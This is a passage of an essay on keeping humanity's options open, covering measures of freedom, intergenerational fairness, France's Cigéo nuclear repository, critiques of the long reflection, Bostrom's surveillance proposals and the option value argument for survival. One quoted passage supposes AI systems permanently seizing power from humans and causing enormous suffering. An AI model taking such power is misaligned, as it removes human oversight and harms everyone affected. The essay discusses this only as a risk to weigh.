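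### Why can't we just count the options?

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that choice matters apart from the thing chosen. In his best-known example, one person fasts and another starves. They eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. To capture the difference, we need a way to measure how much freedom a set of options offers.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three conditions that look harmless:

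- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers any choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They prove that anyone who accepts all three must measure freedom by counting the options. For example, the first condition implies that a town with only a train and a town with only a red bus offer travellers the same freedom. If each town adds a blue bus, the third condition implies that they are still tied. Repeating this kind of step shows that any two menus of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second condition ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

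The counting rule scores a choice between a train and a bus the same as a choice between two buses of different colours, which is hardly a choice at all. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule "naive" and saw the theorem as closer to an impossibility result than a recommendation.

The rule does even worse when most of the options are worthless, as most conceivable futures are. Suppose one civilization can choose among 1,000 constitutions, of which 990 are tyrannies, and another among 50 good ones. The first has 20 times as much freedom by this measure, but only a fifth as many constitutions that anybody would want.

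At the other extreme, we could judge a menu only by its best item. Options that nobody takes would then be worth nothing, and we would lose Sen's distinction between fasting and starving. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, develops a measure that has both extremes as special cases, depending on which preferences we think the person might have. If we consider only one set of preferences, only the best option matters. If we treat every conceivable preference alike, each option is the best under some preference, so the measure simply counts options.

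A sensible measure would lie between the two and consider only preferences that a reasonable person might have. This would exclude the 990 tyrannies. But the remaining options would count because somebody might want them, which is the same reason options matter to Kreps's diner. The more closely a measure of freedom follows the quality of the options, the harder it is to distinguish from option value.

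Someone might instead judge freedom and quality separately and combine them at the end. Sen suggested using people's preferences to supplement the criterion of freedom. According to *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, this gives a fully consistent ranking only if people's preferences already agree with the criterion of freedom. Numerical weights, such as the 0.03V above, avoid the inconsistency, but somebody still has to choose the weight, and the theorems about menus don't help with that choice.

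### Brown Weiss and fairness between generations

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss argued in 1989 that all generations are partners who share the Earth, and that each has a moral duty to pass it on in at least as good a condition as it received it. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) describes her three principles of fairness, which concern options, quality and access. The principle of options requires each generation to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that it doesn't "unduly restrict" what later generations can do about their own problems.

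Brown Weiss separates options from quality. The distinction matters because a generation that handed on clean water and fertile soil, but only one kind of crop and one surviving culture, would do well on quality and badly on options. She thinks later generations should be able to use what they inherit to satisfy their own values, whatever those turn out to be. Jefferson's letter to Madison about laws that expire rests on a similar idea, that no generation has a special right to decide for the others.

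This is the best case for treating choice as a separate criterion, because it appeals to what people owe each other and not to how well things turn out. But much of the principle can also be justified by its results. Farmers with many varieties of wheat, for example, are less likely to lose the whole harvest to a new disease. A world government that ended most of the world's cultures would violate the principle of options, and so would a pathogen that killed everyone, but the word "unduly" leaves open how much cultural loss to accept to avoid extinction.

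### Do people have to exist before they can choose?

One objection is that we should secure humanity's survival before worrying about freedom, because if humanity dies out, no future people will exist to use the options we preserved.

People must survive to have choices, but it doesn't follow that survival should win every trade against choice. You have to be alive to enjoy your friends' company, yet you accept a small risk of death when you drive across town to see them. If the governments decline the world government, there is a 99% chance that later generations will be free to choose how they live. If they accept it, later generations will certainly exist but will have much less to choose between. Anyone who cared about the expected amount of choice would therefore decline.

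This reply leads to an implausible conclusion if we rely on it alone. Someone who cared only about choice would prefer a 1% chance of a free future to certain survival under a benevolent government that left people no choices. Extinction destroys happiness, knowledge and love as well as freedom, so we have to weigh choice against everything else that survival protects.

The objection might also support giving choice more weight than survival, if we have duties only to people who will exist. On that view, extinction wrongs only the people it kills, because people who never exist don't miss the choices they never get. Locking in a permanent constitution wrongs every later generation, whose members can complain that earlier generations decided everything for them.

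Many philosophers reject the view that only people who will exist can matter, because it makes the loss of the whole future seem unimportant. The complaint that a world government would make future people less free also runs into what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Such a government would affect who met whom and when they had children, so before long it would rule over people who would never have been born without it. They could hardly complain that they would have been freer without it, because they would not have existed.

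### Should buried nuclear waste stay retrievable?

Governments already face a practical version of this trade-off. Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the most common plan is to bury it in deep rock. The aim is passive safety, meaning the repository protects people even if nobody looks after it. Governments must also decide how easily later generations should be able to dig the waste up.

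The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) summarizes a four-year project involving 15 countries. It defines reversibility as the ability, in principle, to go back on decisions made during a repository's development, and retrievability as the ability to take out waste already in place. National programmes that require retrievability give three reasons: humility about the future, extra assurance of safety, and the public's wish not to be locked in.

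Retrievability is mostly useful to later generations as a means to other ends, such as repairing a fault, adopting a better way of dealing with the waste, or recovering materials that have become valuable. The public may have a different reason for not wanting to be locked in. Participants at a 2010 conference in Reims concluded that reversibility was more about letting people keep taking part in decisions than about reversing them.

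That seems to support the intrinsic value of choice, though the agency also reports that some of the public pressure comes from unfamiliarity with the technology and may fade as people gain confidence. If it does fade, people probably wanted the option because they weren't sure the repository was safe. We would have better evidence that they valued the choice itself if they still wanted a say once they trusted the repository.

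Keeping waste easy to retrieve has drawbacks. Operators have to delay sealing the tunnels, and until the tunnels are sealed, each generation that inherits the choice also has to maintain and guard the site. Easier access can also make the nuclear material harder to protect from theft. Taking the waste out would expose workers to radiation and might require new buildings to store it.

Guarding the site is also risky if society may not last. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a war or economic collapse prevents the staff from ever closing the repository properly. The total chance is then about 10% over 100 years and 26% over 300.

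Sometimes options and safety go together. Stronger containers cost more, but they hold the waste better and make it easier to remove. The public may also be more willing to accept a repository if the waste can be retrieved. Without a repository, the waste might stay where it is now, in conditions that can't last.

#### How France handles the trade

France plans to bury about 83,000 cubic metres of waste some 500 metres down in a layer of clay near the village of Bure. The project is called Cigéo, and the national waste agency, Andra, would run it. The law that governs it dates from 2016, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) reproduces the main article. Successive generations must be able either to continue the project or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. In particular:

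- The repository must remain reversible for a minimum period, which the government sets when it authorizes the project and which can't be shorter than 100 years.
- Andra must begin with a pilot phase, in which it keeps every package easily retrievable and practises taking some out.
- Reviews of reversibility must take place at least every five years.
- Only a new act of parliament can authorize permanent closure.

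Environmental groups challenged the law because it guarantees nothing after the first 100 years. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, agreed with part of their reasoning. It ruled for the first time that lawmakers who adopt measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment must protect later generations' ability to meet their own needs, "while preserving their freedom of choice in this respect" (English wording from the Conseil d'État's *Storage of radioactive waste*).

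But the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law. It accepted that lawmakers wanted to protect health and the environment, and to avoid leaving the whole burden of the waste to later generations. It also found the law's safeguards sufficient. French lawmakers therefore have to take later generations' freedom of choice into account, but they don't have to keep this choice open forever.

The nuclear safety regulator, ASN, gives priority to safety. In its *Avis n° 2016-AV-0267 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 31 mai 2016* (2016), it accepted that people must be able to adapt the repository and remove waste from it, but on two conditions. Measures that keep the repository reversible must be compatible with its safety goals, both while it operates and after it closes. The operating phase must also end, because the repository can be safe in the long term only if somebody closes it. ASN therefore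 sets a standard of safety and lets people keep whatever options fit within it, rather than giving up some safety for more choice. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency similarly insists that a closed repository must be safe even if nobody can ever retrieve the waste.

Britain favours closure more strongly. Its official advisory committee, CoRWM, recommends disposing of radioactive waste as soon as practicable, at a pace that maintains public confidence, and with no intention of retrieving it after closure.

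ASNR, the French regulator's successor, examined Andra's application in *Avis n° 2025-AV-016 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2025). It found the safety case mature enough for this stage, but asked for more work on fires, explosions and the seals. Before anyone can count on removing packages safely, Andra has to take account of corrosion in the metal parts of the cells that hold the most radioactive waste and show that it can prevent explosions. It also has to study what would happen if people abandoned the repository while it was still open, and whether the repository could be closed early as a precaution.

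Critics doubt that the option is real. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that retrieval seemed possible only in the very first decades of operation, according to Bure en Retz's *EXTRAIT RAPPORT COMMISSION SURETE NUCLEAIRE*, and the environmental federation France Nature Environnement told the inquiry that it would never be technically possible. If they are right, most later generations won't have the choice promised in the law. The planned retrieval tests should help settle the matter, but Andra doesn't expect to start pilot operations until about 2050. It plans to begin earthworks in 2028 and to close the site around 2150.

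nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026) reports that a public inquiry into the Cigéo nuclear waste project ended in July 2026 after receiving 3,166 contributions. In August the inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion, with reservations about parliamentary oversight and reversibility. It wants parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reversibility reviews, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026). As of mid-September, the government had not authorized construction.

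### Where the analogy breaks down

The French regulator can put safety first because it expects one design to meet its standard and still leave options open for a century. In the Strong World Government case, the governments can't have full protection from bioweapons without giving up the choice. If they had to meet a fixed safety standard before considering options, the result would depend entirely on where they set it. They could decline the world government under a standard that allowed a 1% risk of extinction, but they would have to accept it under a slightly stricter one.

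Burying waste is also much less final than locking in a civilization's values under a regime that nobody can overthrow. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that people could still recover waste from a sealed repository thousands of years later if they were willing to pay for a huge engineering project.

The engineers also know how they want the project to end. They keep the repository open temporarily so that they can close it with fewer mistakes. People who want to keep humanity's options open don't know what final state to aim for, or whether there should be one, so they have no obvious time to stop.

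The most important difference is that French lawmakers can assume later generations will exist. A leaking repository could poison the groundwater around Bure, but it wouldn't determine whether anyone is alive in 2150 to decide about closing it. When keeping an option open raises the risk of extinction, the people meant to have the choice may never be born, and the choice loses value as their chance of existing falls.

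## Can a society stay open to change without becoming rigid or unsafe?

Keeping a whole civilization open to change would take far more staff, guards and money than keeping a nuclear repository open, and some critics think the effort would eliminate most of the options it was meant to protect. They mainly object to the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would put off irreversible choices, perhaps for centuries, while it worked out what is valuable.

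### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* that irreversible change is quite ordinary. Small local choices tend to be correlated across people and over time, so within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to reverse, even if reversal remained possible in principle.

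The spread of cars shows how choices that are each reversible can add up to a change that is hard to reverse. Any family that bought a car could have sold it again. But as more families bought them, shops moved out of town centres and builders put up suburbs that no railway served, and few cities could now give up cars without intolerable disruption. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars. A government that wanted to keep the option of doing without them would have had to interfere in millions of ordinary purchases, without knowing in advance which ones mattered.

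To prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, governments have to watch for a few exceptional events. But in an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would take coordination that is "vastly stronger and more intrusive" and would deserve the name "world government". If so, the long reflection would begin with an institution much like the one in the Strong World Government case.

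Hanson also fears that the pause might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the attempt. If ten blocs of countries all had to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, they would all agree only 35% of the time. With 50 blocs, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. If they voted once a century, it would take more than 13,000 years to reach even odds of ending the pause.

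The reflection could instead lapse unless every bloc renewed it. The same ten blocs would then have a 65% chance of ending it at the first vote, perhaps before anyone had learned much. A simple majority would avoid both extremes, but it would let just over half the world make irreversible choices for everybody.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also says that a world government built on existing forms of government probably wouldn't last long, because such governments become less competent at larger scales and meet more resistance. If he is right, the reflection is more likely to collapse early than to become a permanent pause. He worries more about a world government that is competent and has bad values.

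Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that humanity could start a long reflection, sustain it or learn much from it. Just becoming safe enough to begin might require a global government or a single dominant power. Many people would then have to give up short-term gains, so authoritarian institutions would have to stop them from acting in their own interest. Stocker also asks why people who could keep up a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

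If safety and openness conflict at every stage, it may make no sense to plan on securing safety first and reflecting afterwards. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection draws this conclusion from Stocker's and Hanson's criticisms.

In passages from *The Precipice* that Hanson reproduces, Ord warns that a politically uniform world state could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity would be safer with the bare minimum of binding international constraints. Those constraints may be enough to prevent catastrophes, but it's less clear that they could postpone other irreversible choices. Ord's examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt new biological forms. Inspectors would have to watch clinics in every country to stop parents from editing embryos, whereas they could stop an interstellar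 launch by watching a small number of sites.

### Would a pause make people worse at thinking?

If the pause also held back physical progress, it might damage the reasoning it was meant to allow. In war and commerce, misunderstanding the world has harsh consequences. An army that believes its own propaganda may lose, and a company that misjudges its customers may go bankrupt. A society with no wars, a fixed population and no new territory would have fewer checks of this kind. Good arguments would still help ideas spread, but ideas also spread because they are fun to believe or because doubters lose their friends.

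Experience can help us answer moral questions. Our view of freedom, for example, depends partly on what people do when they have it, and we can learn that only by watching them. Science and engineering also train people to follow an argument to a conclusion they dislike, which is useful in moral philosophy.

A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* points out that any step in an argument may be wrong, so the longer people reason without checking their conclusions against the world, the more likely they are to make a catastrophic mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, there is only a 37% chance that 100 steps are all correct.

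A lack of growth would also change politics. In a growing economy, most people can become better off without taking anything from anyone else. If total output is fixed, one group can gain only at another's expense, and moral arguments become useful for claiming a larger share. People might write a lot of moral philosophy during the pause, but much of it would be written to justify those claims.

These worries are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. People with cruel and false beliefs have often gained from war, and companies can prosper by selling things that make their customers worse at thinking. Japan largely closed itself to the outside world for more than two centuries and fell behind in industrial technology. But its rulers also censored books, so we can learn little from its experience about a worldwide period of free debate.

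Much depends on how long the pause lasts. People now use about one nine-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. If their energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match that amount in about 460 years, and waste heat would make the planet dangerously hot well before then. A few decades of reflection on Earth would therefore be compatible with ordinary growth, but ten thousand years would be compatible only if people learned to get richer without using more energy.

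The same reader concludes that humanity should reflect while it expands. *For A Deep Reflection* contains the objection that if people had set out for the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Small experiments on Earth would give people some of the experience they would gain from expanding, and mistakes would be easier to undo.

### Fixing some rules to keep the rest open

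In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He expects that without those protections, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power would suppress all the others. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) has the same tension, since its conditions for a viatopia include both open options and stability.

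Hanson quotes the paradox in his review of the book, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, and replies that measures meant to prevent lock-in could cause it. Competition may eventually make everyone's values converge, but he thinks they would converge much faster if central organizations had the power to regulate competition. This might happen under the international rules MacAskill considers to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law restrains monopolies. MacAskill also favours fairly free migration, because we can learn which societies are better from where people choose to move. But a country popular enough to reach its limit would have to turn migrants away, and we would lose that evidence.

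Constitutions provide the closest precedent. An eternity clause forbids any amendment to part of a constitution. According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 had unamendable provisions, compared with 27% of those adopted between 1945 and 1988. *Eternity clause*, an article on whether these provisions give real protection, reports them in 59 of the 193 written constitutions in force.

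The best-known unamendable provision is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. Written after the Weimar Republic failed, it prohibits amendments that would affect human dignity, the division of the country into federal states, or the basic principles of a democratic and social federal state. Democracy keeps later decisions open, and federalism spreads power. But the article also protects human dignity and the social state, which are substantive values, even if most people share them.

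Other drafters have made worse choices. Article V of the United States Constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Portugal's 1976 constitution was meant to permanently protect collective ownership of the main means of production, but parliament removed the protection in 1989. People escaped the first mistake because the clause expired, and the second because parliament could amend the clause itself. An AGI-enforced constitution might allow neither expiry nor amendment, so a mistake in it would matter far more.

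Perhaps a society could make only its procedures permanent. The American legal scholar John Hart Ely similarly argued that judges should keep the political process open and leave most substantive values to voters. Critics including Laurence Tribe replied that this approach requires just as many controversial value judgments as the alternatives.

The critics have a point. A rule that gives everybody a vote doesn't settle whether AI systems get one, and a right to leave one's community conflicts with the values of communities that regard leaving as betrayal. But some rules restrict future choices much less than others. We can compare them by asking whether people who came to hold very different values could still reach the society they wanted without breaking the rule. Regular elections, free speech and a ban on permanent rule by any one group do well on this test, while a permanent division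 of the galaxies does badly. A ban on slavery also locks in a moral view, but few of us would want to keep slavery as an option.

Rules can also be hard to change without being permanent. Suppose an amendment must win two votes held ten years apart. An amendment driven by a passing panic, with a 10% chance in each vote, would win both only 1% of the time. One that reflects a lasting change of mind, with an 80% chance in each vote, would win both 64% of the time. This rule would block most sudden mistakes, but also about a third of the changes that people really want.

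### Why standing still may be unsafe

A society could stay free and flexible and still be in danger. Bostrom compares humanity's present condition to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and drift through space for even longer, but in midair it will soon run out of fuel. If it burns just enough to hover, it will only delay the crash. It would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory, even if that means passing through a less sustainable state.

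The rocket analogy is a good argument against waiting in a dangerous condition. It is weaker against a long reflection that begins after humanity is safe, which would be more like drifting through space. It also makes the choice look easier than it is. Rocket engineers know which way is up and can work out how fast to burn the fuel, but Bostrom admits that nobody knows how to minimize existential risk.

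Humanity might be unable to stay open to change safely, because a new technology could destroy it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Balls can't be put back once drawn, and Bostrom thinks that only luck has saved us from a black one.

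Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks us to suppose anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would have failed sooner or later, because somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. In the version he calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, people give up electricity and glass, and the authorities execute anyone caught with forbidden materials.

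Bostrom thinks the world is exposed to such inventions because it is in what he calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no global institution can reliably stop states from doing so. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition.

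He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. "Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction were unlikely. People might survive a first disaster of that size and then build the institutions they needed, though they would have to do it in a crisis.

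Improving people's values wouldn't provide enough protection. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and can't be deterred, or more than 8,000 people among 8 billion. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause a disaster. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the group would prevent a disaster in only a small share of cases.

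The remaining option is to stop the attackers, and the police would have to be almost perfect. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000, they could have no more than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of missing any given attacker. Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs look for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate what the programs find. At $140 per person per year, he calculates, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

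Anyone who wants science to continue during a long reflection has to accept the risk that it will produce dangerous new technologies. Stopping research would avoid that risk but leave existing dangers in place, and governments could enforce a ban only with the kind of intrusive control that Hanson fears.

Bostrom acknowledges the danger in his solution. In a note to his 2013 paper, he warns that without adequate safeguards, coordination strong enough to monitor everyone or censor dangerous information indefinitely would create very serious existential risks of its own, including permanent stagnation and a repressive totalitarian regime. In the later paper he calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody may one day activate it.

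He defends it by arguing that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from starting in a crisis. He also says his argument supports only limited powers, to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. But the equipment could be used for much more than that, because a camera that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect someone organizing a protest.

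### Delaying a few decisions and dispersing power

A society can stay flexible without halting all change. Hanson concedes that people might manage to slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, to think more about especially important actions. This is close to MacAskill's proposal to delay claims on resources in space. Forethought suggests, for instance, that a treaty could allow travel beyond the solar system only for verified scientific purposes. Such a clause would affect almost nobody for decades and wouldn't interfere with how people live on Earth.

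The reply is a good answer to Hanson's charge that reflection would need an all-powerful government, but it means letting ordinary irreversible change continue. If people's values drift badly in the meantime, they may be less able to choose well what to do with the still unclaimed stars.

Some safety measures can also be selective. Bostrom suggests monitoring the staff of certain biology laboratories and having a small number of companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else. These are far less intrusive than cameras around everyone's necks, although he thinks they would protect us against only some possible black balls.

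Dispersing power also offers protection, because separate societies can correct mistakes that a central authority would keep. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of MacAskill, argues that anyone who fears rigidity should think about the practices and institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. It adds that a plurality of values doesn't require permanent war.

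Suppose a new system of government has a 30% chance of turning out badly. If a world authority adopts it, there is a 30% chance that everyone will live under a bad system with nothing better to compare it to. If ten societies each independently choose a system with the same risk, about three will choose badly, so the average result is no better at first. But the chance of all ten choosing badly is less than one in 100,000, and the unlucky societies can copy the others.

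Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, so a sensible compromise might be to put the few technologies that could kill everyone under global control and leave most other matters to separate societies. But whoever runs the global controls might use them for other purposes.

Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system so that it can operate only with the permission of several independent parties. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant's control. If all five must agree, the chance a tyrant can use the system is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 5% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, there is a 23% chance the system won't operate when it is needed. Requiring any three of the five reduces that chance to about 0.1%, but raises the tyrant's chance to about 0.9%. These figures assume that the parties fail independently, which they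 wouldn't if the same government had appointed them all.

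## Would future decision-makers use their options well?

Safeguards like these make it harder for a tyrant to take control, but an open option is useful only if the people who hold it choose well. The manager in the land model makes the later choice herself, but if humanity puts off a large decision for a century, other people will make it, and they may want something quite different from us.

### The option value argument for survival

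Nobody can bring humanity back once it dies out, but if it survives, later generations can learn whether settling other planets would be good, and change course or stop if it wouldn't. So even someone who doubts that the future will be good has a reason to prevent extinction for now. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, quotes MacAskill's 2014 version of this argument, which says that a surviving humanity can always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its population. Bostrom relies on a similar idea when he suggests that a wiser humanity should acquire the means to end its own existence.

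The option value argument matters most to people who take downside-focused views seriously. On these views, preventing suffering and other bad things is much more important than creating good ones. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone who gives suffering 200 times as much weight as happiness would judge that future bad, and worse with every planet people settle. According to the argument, someone who is unsure of this view should protect humanity anyway, because if the view is right, their descendants will discover this and stay on Earth.

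### Missing when most needed

Lukas Gloor, who has written about the practical implications of downside-focused views, calls this the naive argument from option value. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (Winston, 2023), an EA Forum post, reproduces his objection that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds control the future, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. Nobody in those futures would use the option to stop. Winston asks why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect carefully and put an end to it.

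The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni on two ways of passing such a point. People might settle distant stars before thinking enough about morality, and then be too far apart to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans and cause enormous suffering themselves.

The objection requires good decision-makers to be rare only in the bad futures. Suppose 20% of futures are bad, each with a value of −10, and people are able and willing to stop in half of all futures. If bad futures are as likely as good ones to contain such people, the option to stop is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or 1. If only 5% of bad futures contain them, the option is worth 0.2 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.1, even though half of all futures still do.

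Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. In their example, we are equally unsure whether a downside-focused view is correct and whether the people or machines in charge will share our considered values or be indifferent to them. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

| | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
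|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused view is correct | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to settle |
| Balanced view is correct | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, so the option is worth 2.5. If every ruler stopped whenever stopping was better, the average would be 25, and the option would be worth 28.75. Good rulers stop and prevent a loss of 10, but the rulers who cause the loss of 100 don't stop because they don't care about it.

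In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the value of the future a 90% chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, and estimated that the option was worth 0.07. If the possible values formed a bell curve centred on zero, a perfect decision-maker who stopped every bad future would gain about 0.22, roughly three times as much.

### Testing the argument step by step

Rozendal breaks Bostrom's version of the argument into premises:

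1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, then keeping or strengthening our capacity to tell what is valuable, and to steer toward it, has great option value.
3. So keeping that capacity has great option value.
4. Preventing extinction preserves it.

It follows that preventing extinction has great option value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the value of letting later generations decide depends on what we are uncertain about. We have a lot to gain if we don't know which moral view is right but expect them to be well-meaning and better informed, and nothing to gain if our main doubt is whether they will care about morality at all. We also can't assume that waiting will settle the moral questions soon. Rozendal notes that every known theory of how to compare populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable.

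Rozendal mainly challenges premise 2. Civilization meets two of the usual conditions for high option value, because its future worth is uncertain and its loss would be permanent. But high option value also requires that people be able to act on what they learn, which is less certain. Future humanity might be unable or unwilling to change course.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that modest progress isn't enough. To decide on moral grounds not to settle space, people would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness to turn down large profits. They would also have to coordinate, because a single group could start settling on its own. If 1,000 independent groups could each launch a ship, and each had a 99.9% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them held back would be only 37%.

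The power to end civilization carries the opposite danger, because one group could use it against everyone else's wishes. Rozendal warns that a few ambitious people might do so even if the future looked overwhelmingly good. If each of the 1,000 groups had a 0.1% chance of making this mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Bostrom's condition that humanity must first become wise is therefore very hard to meet if many groups hold this power.

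Rozendal argues that if future people had the ability and the motivation to change course, their future would probably be good anyway, so they would seldom need to stop. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a wise civilization that learns it can't avoid doing more harm than good.

This argument is convincing about the option to stop, but people can also use their options to make a fairly good future better. In the earlier constitution example, the option to learn before choosing was worth 0.15V, where V is the future's potential value, even though no possible constitution was bad enough to make anyone want to end civilization. Futures with wise and capable people in charge probably look good largely because those people can correct mistakes, so the fact that these futures look good doesn't mean the ability to correct mistakes is worth little.

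Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave this wider benefit out of their figure for option value because their estimates of how good the future will be already assume that people can learn and adapt. Adding the benefit would count it twice.

Premise 4 seems weaker to begin with. Humanity must survive to recognize value and steer toward it, but it may survive and do neither. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's version than for Rozendal's. Bostrom wrote that we must prevent any existential catastrophe, which would include permanent rule by people who wasted nearly all of the future's value, while Rozendal narrowed the requirement to preventing extinction.

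### Whose options are they?

People find it natural to keep their options open because they usually do it for themselves. A student who puts off choosing a career expects to have much the same values in two years. She might become selfish or lose her ideals, but she still has more reason to trust her future self than to trust a stranger.

Keeping options open for humanity's descendants means trusting strangers to choose well. One reader of Winston's post thinks even thoughtful people might use their freedom terribly. They might risk enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, punish outsiders and dissenters severely, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. The reader imagines machines that hold a long reflection on whether to fill the universe with green or blue paperclips, but this reflection would not reassure anyone else.

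Humanity as a whole may never get to choose, either. Whoever holds power at the time will decide, and that might be a parliament, a dictator, a company or an AI system. A path that looks flexible because nobody has settled anything yet may only leave the decision to whoever wins the next struggle for power.

An option can therefore have negative value. The proof that option value is never negative assumed that the manager who learns what the land is worth also makes the choice. Suppose instead that she retires after the first period and a successor decides. As before, development is worth 10 in the second period, and preservation is worth either 2 or 16. She could leave a binding instruction to develop, worth 10, without learning the value of preservation. The table shows what happens if she lets her successor choose.

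| The successor's aims | Average result, by the manager's standards | Value of leaving the choice open |
|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 13 | +3 |
| Indifferent, so the choice is random | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Opposite to hers | 6 | −4 |

A successor whose aims are opposite to the manager's preserves the land when preservation is worth 2 and develops it when preservation is worth 16. The better informed this successor is, the more reliably they make the wrong choice. If the successor's aims are either the same as the manager's or opposite, she should leave the choice open only if she is at least 57% confident that they are the same.

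Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future decision-makers are far more likely to be indifferent to our values than opposed to them. Of the countless things they might want, very few are the exact opposite of what we want. A machine that maximizes paperclips, for example, has no particular dislike of human happiness. But indifference can still do great harm. People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. A powerful civilization might similarly create huge numbers of conscious beings as tools and ignore how they felt.

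They do argue that one narrow option, choosing for altruistic reasons not to settle space, is very unlikely to have negative value. People who held back for the sake of others would be unlikely to do so in exactly the cases where we would have wanted them to go ahead. This reasoning does not apply to the general power to choose any course of action.

The risk that future rulers may choose badly justifies committing now only if we have reason to think that present rulers would choose better. Committing now still leaves the decision to whoever is in power at the time. A dictator who wanted to impose a permanent constitution could say that later generations can't be trusted, and every generation tends to find its own values obviously correct. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that many of our ancestors' moral views disgust us, and that ours would disgust them.

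### Survival and lock-in

Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, even for people who lean toward downside-focused views. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain after a long reflection, and a surviving humanity could reduce it. Later discoveries might also change how we think about these risks, for example by revealing that inaction allows more suffering than we realized. If careful thought led most people to a more optimistic moral view, they would probably make the future better by that view's standards than we now expect.

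He doesn't think these reasons make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives the optimistic views only a small chance of being right. He thinks they become highly relevant at higher probabilities.

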